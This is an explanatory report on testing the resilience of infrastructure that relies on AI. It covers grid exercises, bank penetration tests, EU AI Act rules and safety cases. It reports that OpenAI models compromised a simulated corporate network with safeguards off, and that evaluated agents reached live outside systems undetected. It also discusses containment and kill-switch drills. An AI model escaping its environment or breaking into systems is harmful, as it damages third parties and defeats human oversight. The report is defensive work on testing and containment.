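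In North America, NERC's rules require a test of each black-start unit at least once every three years. During the test, the unit has to start without help from the grid and supply power to the equipment it connects to. Operators check the rest of their restoration plan mainly through simulation and training, so a real blackout may be the first time all the parts have to work together.

AI could add a circular dependency to the process of restoring power after a blackout. Suppose a control room relies on a model to forecast how much power each district will draw, and the model runs in a distant data centre. The control room needs the model to restore the grid, but the data centre or the network connecting them may need grid power. Batteries and generators would help only until they ran out. Operators could look for such dependencies by disconnecting the control room's staff training system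 from the internet and all AI services, then asking staff to work through the restoration plan.

### GridEx VIII

Much of a recovery consists of people exchanging information and making decisions, which they can practise without touching any equipment. The largest such exercise for North America's grid is GridEx, which NERC's information-sharing centre hosts every two years. The latest, GridEx VIII, was on 18 and 19 November 2025, and senior leaders held a separate discussion on the 20th.

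More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (APPA, 2025). Some of the increase came from new ways of participating (SecurityWeek, 2025).

Participants stayed at their own workplaces. According to the training organisation SANS, a control team near Washington sent them messages describing imaginary events, and they practised their procedures and exchanged simulated reports. One aim was to find weaknesses in their backup communication methods.

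The GridEx VIII scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats (RTO Insider, *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement*, 2026). NERC released its findings on 2 March 2026. Walton reports that grid companies had "growing concern" about drone attacks and whether they could protect critical equipment (*Drone-Attack Simulation Exposed A Grid Vulnerability*, 2026). Industry groups want new tools and legal powers to deal with drones.

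The 2023 exercise focused on restoring the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack. More than 15,000 people took part, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. Its recommendations included better coordination between governments and industry and ways to keep voice and data links working, according to Daily Energy Insider.

These figures show how many people practised but don't measure how well they did. GridEx would provide stronger evidence if its organisers also published the same performance measurements after each exercise, such as how long participants took to reach one another after losing phone service. Google made this kind of measurement when it counted how many people could find its emergency plan.

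No well-known national exercise has been based on a failure caused by an AI system. The nearest example is a much smaller exercise in June 2024, when CISA brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for four hours to discuss a security incident involving an AI system.

An AI-caused scenario would test different skills, because it might begin with no attacker and no obvious damage. For example, several utilities could receive slightly wrong demand forecasts from the same supplier's model without knowing that they shared it. They would have to notice the pattern, decide whether to stop using the model, and reach a supplier whose phone lines were busy with calls from other customers. GridEx could add such a scenario to its next exercise, due in 2027, at little extra cost, because the organisers would only need to write different messages.

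### Threat-led tests of banks

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, requires some banks and other financial institutions to undergo threat-led penetration testing. Unlike GridEx participants, most staff at these institutions don't know that a test is under way. Regulators select the institutions, mainly those whose failure could disrupt the financial system, and each must normally do the test at least every three years.

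Specialists first study which attackers are most likely to target the bank and what they would want. Testers then spend at least 12 weeks imitating those attackers on the bank's live systems. A small group inside the bank knows about the test and can stop it, but the security staff respond as they would to a real intrusion. Afterwards the testers and security staff review the events together, and the bank prepares a plan to fix the weaknesses.

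The secrecy makes this a test of detection. A bank with excellent response procedures may still fail because nobody noticed the intrusion. But a single test covers only the attacks the testers tried. Most findings also remain confidential, for good reason, so outsiders learn little about how well banks perform.

The tests imitate people with hostile aims, so they could easily miss damage that an AI agent does by mistake. A bank could adapt the method by giving testers the same permissions as one of its AI agents. The testers would find out how far harmful commands sent with those permissions could reach and how long staff took to notice.

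### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

Threat-led tests take skilled people months. AI models can now do some of this work cheaply, which helps both testers and attackers. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates advanced AI, measures this ability on simulated company networks. The hardest network so far, Zero Energy, models the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive research.

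Unlike the AI Security Institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had compromised it without human help in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

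| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All 12 attempts succeeded, which implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions.

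Those conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' help with hacking. The network had automatic security controls, but no staff were watching it or responding to attacks. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold.

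Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. This could have made the task easier or harder, since a smaller network is simpler to explore but offers fewer ways in. The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

The result is strong evidence that AI can break into a well-built but unmonitored office network from a partial foothold. It is much weaker evidence about a power company, because the company's operational technology may be separate from its office network and its staff may notice an intruder. Martin reported in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), that attacks had not yet risen as sharply as patching had. Even so, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber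 capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

For resilience, the most important gap in the test is the lack of defenders, who would have more time to catch a slow intruder. If a security team has a 20% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, it has a 96% chance of noticing within 15 hours but only 67% within 5. If the hourly chance is 2%, those figures fall to 26% within 15 hours and 10% within 5. As models get faster, the same team catches fewer of them. A useful next test would put real security staff on duty and measure how often they noticed the model in time to stop it.

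The institute plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that the results distinguish breaking in from moving around afterwards.

An operator could also use such models to test its own defences. At $168 a run, a weekly test on a copy of its network would cost less than $9,000 a year in model use, though building the copy and supervising the tests would probably cost far more. The operator would also have to keep the model inside the copy.

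### Containment and recovery

In the summer of 2026, AI models under security evaluation reached other organisations' live systems, and in one case nobody noticed for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

A test environment is therefore a safeguard that can fail, and engineers should test it before they put an agent inside. They could run a harmless program in it that tries to contact an outside computer they control. If a message gets through, they have found an opening before the agent could. Even specialists can easily make setup errors, as Zero Energy showed, although internet access remained off in that test. Leaving out the network connection is safer than relying on a rule that blocks it. The logs and the off switch should be outside the environment, where the agent can't change them.

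Recovery plans have to allow for late discovery. Backups protected from deletion for 30 days are little help if an AI agent damaged the data 60 days before anyone noticed, because every remaining copy may contain the damage. Keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year takes only about 42 copies and gives staff older versions to restore. Staff should practise restoring an older copy and replacing every password and access key the agent might have seen.

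Operators can also practise stopping an agent during ordinary work. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about AI systems that respond to incidents, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. In a drill, a manager could announce without warning that an agent has gone wrong and time how long staff take to cut off its access. If staff need 10 minutes and the agent takes 30 actions a minute, it could take 300 more actions before they stop it. Limiting it to one action a minute would reduce that to 10.

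## What regulators require and how a safety case is built

Most drills and fault-injection tests are voluntary. Some tests are compulsory, such as the threat-led tests of European banks and the regular tests of North America's black-start units, but the rules requiring them don't deal specifically with AI. The European Union's AI Act does, and the US and its allies have issued joint, non-binding guidance on AI in operational technology.

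### When infrastructure AI counts as high-risk

The AI Act applies most of its technical requirements only to "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, the adopted text (European Union, 2024) classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Which infrastructure systems must meet those requirements therefore depends on the definition of a safety component, which lawmakers rewrote in July 2026.

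Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only efficiency, convenience or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from its draft guidelines.

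| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Senses pressure in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Spots anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdowns | Yes |
| Warns a grid control room that an outage may be coming | No |
| Forecasts electricity demand | No |
| Predicts the load on a computer network | No |

The third and fourth systems might run almost the same software. The Commission excludes the outage warning because it is one precaution among several and a person decides what to do about it. It also excludes a model that forecasts imbalances on the grid because it sees no direct link between the model and any harm, though it acknowledges that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

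Those examples may become outdated, because the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May, two months before the definition changed. The new wording about failures that endanger people could bring some of the excluded systems back in. Final guidelines were expected by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

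An AI controller that doses chlorine would very probably count as high-risk, since an overdose can injure people. The AI systems linked to the outages at Amazon and Cloudflare probably would not. Amazon's Kiro is a general coding tool. Cloudflare's model detected bots, and an explanatory note in the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. The Act works best for AI that somebody has already recognised as important to safety, and those outages began in systems that nobody had recognised as such.

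### Robustness without a number

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lives. Suppliers must state accuracy figures in the instructions. Systems must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in themselves and their surroundings, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Suppliers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in service, its supplier must control the risk that biased outputs will feed back into later decisions.

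The article sets no failure rate, recovery time or compulsory test. A second copy of the same model might count as a backup, although it would share the original's faults. Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late, which is one reason the EU gave for postponing the rules.

### Dates and exemptions

The requirements for high-risk AI in infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July changes postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028.

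Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one pump controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This gives suppliers a reason to keep an old design even when a better one exists. It also makes the definition of "significant" very important. Replacing the language model inside a product should count as significant, because the old operating record is weak evidence of how the new version will behave.

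National authorities will enforce the rules for infrastructure. The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for many systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, but the July changes exclude critical infrastructure from that arrangement.

### Reporting serious incidents

Suppliers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines, which start when the supplier or, in some cases, the operator learns of the incident.

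| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Most other serious incidents | 15 days |

The European Commission (2025) repeats the word "irreversible" in its draft guidance on reporting. Read literally, the word could exclude many outages, because operators usually restore service. A blackout that ended after 16 hours might not qualify under the first row, though it would still be reportable if it seriously harmed someone's health or property. Near misses are not reportable.

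The AI Act makes a further exception for suppliers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Under the Act, they need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the draft guidance as applying this exception to sectors covered by NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services. Companies would then not have to report the same event twice, but anyone counting AI failures in infrastructure would have to combine records from several authorities.

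The July changes postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, but not the duty to report incidents involving them, which took effect in August 2026. It is therefore unclear who has to report before December 2027.

### The joint guidance on operational technology

CISA, the NSA, Australia's cyber agency and six partners published guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether a particular use is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. Operators are not legally required to follow it.

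CISA and its partners give more specific advice than the AI Act. They tell operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They also advise operators to set thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system, and to write the steps for bypassing or replacing the AI into their emergency procedures. Under this advice, operators should test a new system on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic equipment outside the live plant, before putting it into service.

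Another recommendation is to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose an AI checks pumps 10,000 times a year and a real fault is present in 10 of those checks. If it catches 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 9,990 checks, staff receive about 109 alarms, of which only 9 are real. An operator who ignores an alarm will therefore usually be right, even though the AI is correct in about 99% of checks.

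The agencies warn that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing. They also say it is unclear whether tools that explain an AI's decisions are good enough for operational technology.

### After the November outages

Officials responded to the outages of November 2026 mainly with investigations and requests for money. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Duffy told senators that the government had not supervised the contractor L3Harris closely enough. According to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026), Duffy's department then asked its inspector general to investigate the company's pre-deployment testing, installation work and network monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had not handed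 over test logs.

The administration requested $30 billion for air traffic control days before the ground stop and raised the request to $50 billion afterwards. NPR reports that lawmakers from both parties asked for an itemised account. Skinner (2026) reports in *FAA Upgrade Called ‘Absolute Failure’ During Nationwide Ground Stop Hearing* that one of them, Representative Troy Nehls, said the FAA had deployed less than 20% of its previous modernisation programme.

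New equipment could remove some old weaknesses, but the ground stop began while a technician was installing new equipment. The inspector general's questions about testing therefore seem at least as important as the budget. Microsoft declared an internal "Code Red" after its email outage (Hale, 2026). None of these steps requires operators to test how their services would cope with a failed AI system.

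### Safety integrity levels

Engineers had methods for judging safety equipment long before these rules. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a shut-off system closing a valve when pressure gets too high. The main international standard, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously.

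| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

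The required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much the shut-off must reduce the risk. Suppose pressure surges would burst a water main once every 5 years without protection, and the utility will accept one burst in 1,000 years. The shut-off must then stop all but one surge in 200, which requires SIL 2.

Engineers can calculate a hardware failure rate from how often valves stick and circuits burn out. Software faults are design mistakes rather than wear, and operating records can't demonstrate the lowest rates in the table within any reasonable time. IEC 61508 therefore requires suitable working methods for software, with stricter methods at higher levels. Programmers write down each requirement, trace it to the code that fulfils it, review that code and test its branches.

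Learned software fits this poorly. Nobody can identify which numbers in a neural network fulfil a requirement such as "close the valve above 8 bar". Testing every line of code reveals little, because nearly all the calculations run for any input. Retraining can change the network's behaviour everywhere, so engineers can't check only the part they meant to change. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

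The usual solution is to keep AI out of the safety function. A simple guard meets the required safety integrity level (SIL), and the AI optimises the plant within the guard's limits.

### Newer standards

Some uses don't allow that separation. A driverless car has to recognise a pedestrian before any of its systems can brake for one, and only learned software recognises pedestrians well. Several newer standards try to deal with such cases.

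ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI by how it affects safety and by how well existing methods apply to it. The second scale runs from models simple enough for engineers to check in the traditional way to models for which no known set of methods is adequate. The report imposes no requirements, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them.

Other standards cover particular products. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard that Philip Koopman helped write, covers autonomous products more generally. The AI standards that CISA and its partners recommend, from the European standards body ETSI, concern security, so they don't address mistakes made by a plant's own AI.

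None of these documents provides a way to measure a one-in-a-billion failure rate in a neural network. UL 4600 instead requires the developer to provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### A safety case for a pump scheduler

A safety case consists of a claim about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, following an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform that killed 167 people.

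Suppose a water utility wants an AI to schedule its pumps. The town's storage tank holds six hours of supply. The AI would fill it at night, when electricity is cheap, and let the level fall during the day. The utility's main claim is that using the AI will not make the tank overflow or leave the town without water. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Test that supports it | Assumption that would sink it |
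|---|---|---|
| The tank can't overflow, whatever the AI commands | Proof of the overflow guard, and monthly timing of the inlet valve | Nobody has added a pump that fills the tank faster |
| A fixed rule takes over when the tank is down to two hours' supply | Simulated faults on a digital twin, then switching off the AI on a quiet day | The rule has its own working level sensor |
| If the rule fails too, staff can start the pumps by hand before the tank is empty | Unannounced drills, judged by the slowest result, 40 minutes | Two hours' supply remains when the alarm sounds |
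| Staff can reverse a bad update before it does harm | A trial on one pump and a rehearsed rollback | The supplier never changes the model without telling the utility |

The argument connects these claims. If the AI pumps too much water, the guard closes the valve. If it pumps too little, the fixed rule takes over, and if that fails, people take over. If the fourth claim holds, a bad update is less likely to trigger these three protections. The case doesn't rely on the AI forecasting demand well, since a poor forecast raises the electricity bill but doesn't leave the town without water.

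The assumptions need as much attention as the tests. If a manager lowers the reserve to half an hour, the 40-minute drill result no longer supports the third claim. A rule that the utility must review the case after every software update would miss this, because the software hasn't changed. The case should name someone to check each assumption and specify how often.

Even if every row is right, the case may omit a hazard. Water that stands in a tank slowly loses its chlorine. An AI that kept the tank nearly full and drew on it as little as possible could eventually supply stale water while satisfying all four claims. The utility would need a fifth claim, supported by chlorine measurements at the tank's outlet.

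Confidence in the whole case also falls with each claim it depends on. If the utility is 95% sure of each of the four claims, and they are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A longer case helps only if the extra material makes the individual claims more certain.

### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had most likely reached a hot air pipe. The aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had completed for the Ministry of Defence the year before, should have identified that danger.

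The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and found it full of errors. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open, many with only a vague recommendation for further work.

Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She said engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe instead. The people arguing that the pump scheduler is safe would be open to the same bias. They began with the hazards their safeguards could handle, which may be why they didn't think of stale water.

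Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias is a reason to change how people write them. One remedy is to record doubts in the case itself. Next to the claim about manual operation, for example, the writers might note "we have never drilled this during a power cut" and keep the note until someone resolves the doubt. A regulator can then see the weakest points without searching for them. Haddon-Cave also wanted shorter documents, written by people who know the equipment, and suggested calling them "risk cases".

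The other remedy is to have an outsider challenge the safety case, but formal independence is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do its job properly. A challenger also needs access to the equipment, enough time and a reason to find faults. The utility could pay an outside engineer to spend a week trying to break the pump scheduler on the digital twin, then publish a list of the engineer's findings and what it did about them.

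These remedies are convincing, though there is little direct evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Regulators usually introduce safety cases alongside inspections and other reforms, so it is hard to measure the effect of safety cases alone. Their clearest benefit is that they put assumptions in writing, where someone else can check them.

### Forecasts as evidence

How much regulators should require depends partly on how likely a disaster is. Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicted in February that by 2028 misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country. Its analyst Wam Voster said the cause might be a flawed update or "a misplaced decimal". In Gartner's example, a model misclassifies ordinary demand on a power grid as instability and cuts off power to whole regions.

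The announcement contains no data, probability or method. The report behind it is for Gartner's clients, so outsiders can't check whether it has a better basis. The prediction is also hard to score because Gartner doesn't say how large or long a shutdown must be to count, or whether "by 2028" includes that year.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing data matter. The G20 has 19 member countries besides the European Union and the African Union. Suppose each country has the same chance of such a shutdown every year, independent of the others, and the forecast covers two years, or 38 country-years.

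| Yearly chance in each country | Chance of at least one shutdown in two years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 5% | 86% |

Gartner's prediction is reasonable only if the yearly chance is near the bottom of the table, and nobody has the records needed to tell which row is correct.

Gartner also sells advice to the security executives it addresses, and the announcement advertises its conferences. This gives the company an incentive to choose a dramatic forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. A forecaster could earn more trust by attaching a probability to each prediction and publishing how earlier ones turned out. If events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, a regulator would have reason to rely on the forecaster's predictions.

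The mechanism Gartner describes is plausible, and its recommendations of override switches, digital twins and rollback make sense even if such a failure is very unlikely. Its example also shows a difficulty in applying the EU's rules. In the Commission's draft examples, a model that only forecasts electricity demand is not high-risk. If the same forecast could automatically trigger the disconnection of a region, the new definition would probably make the model high-risk, so a regulator would have to know what the model's output is connected to.
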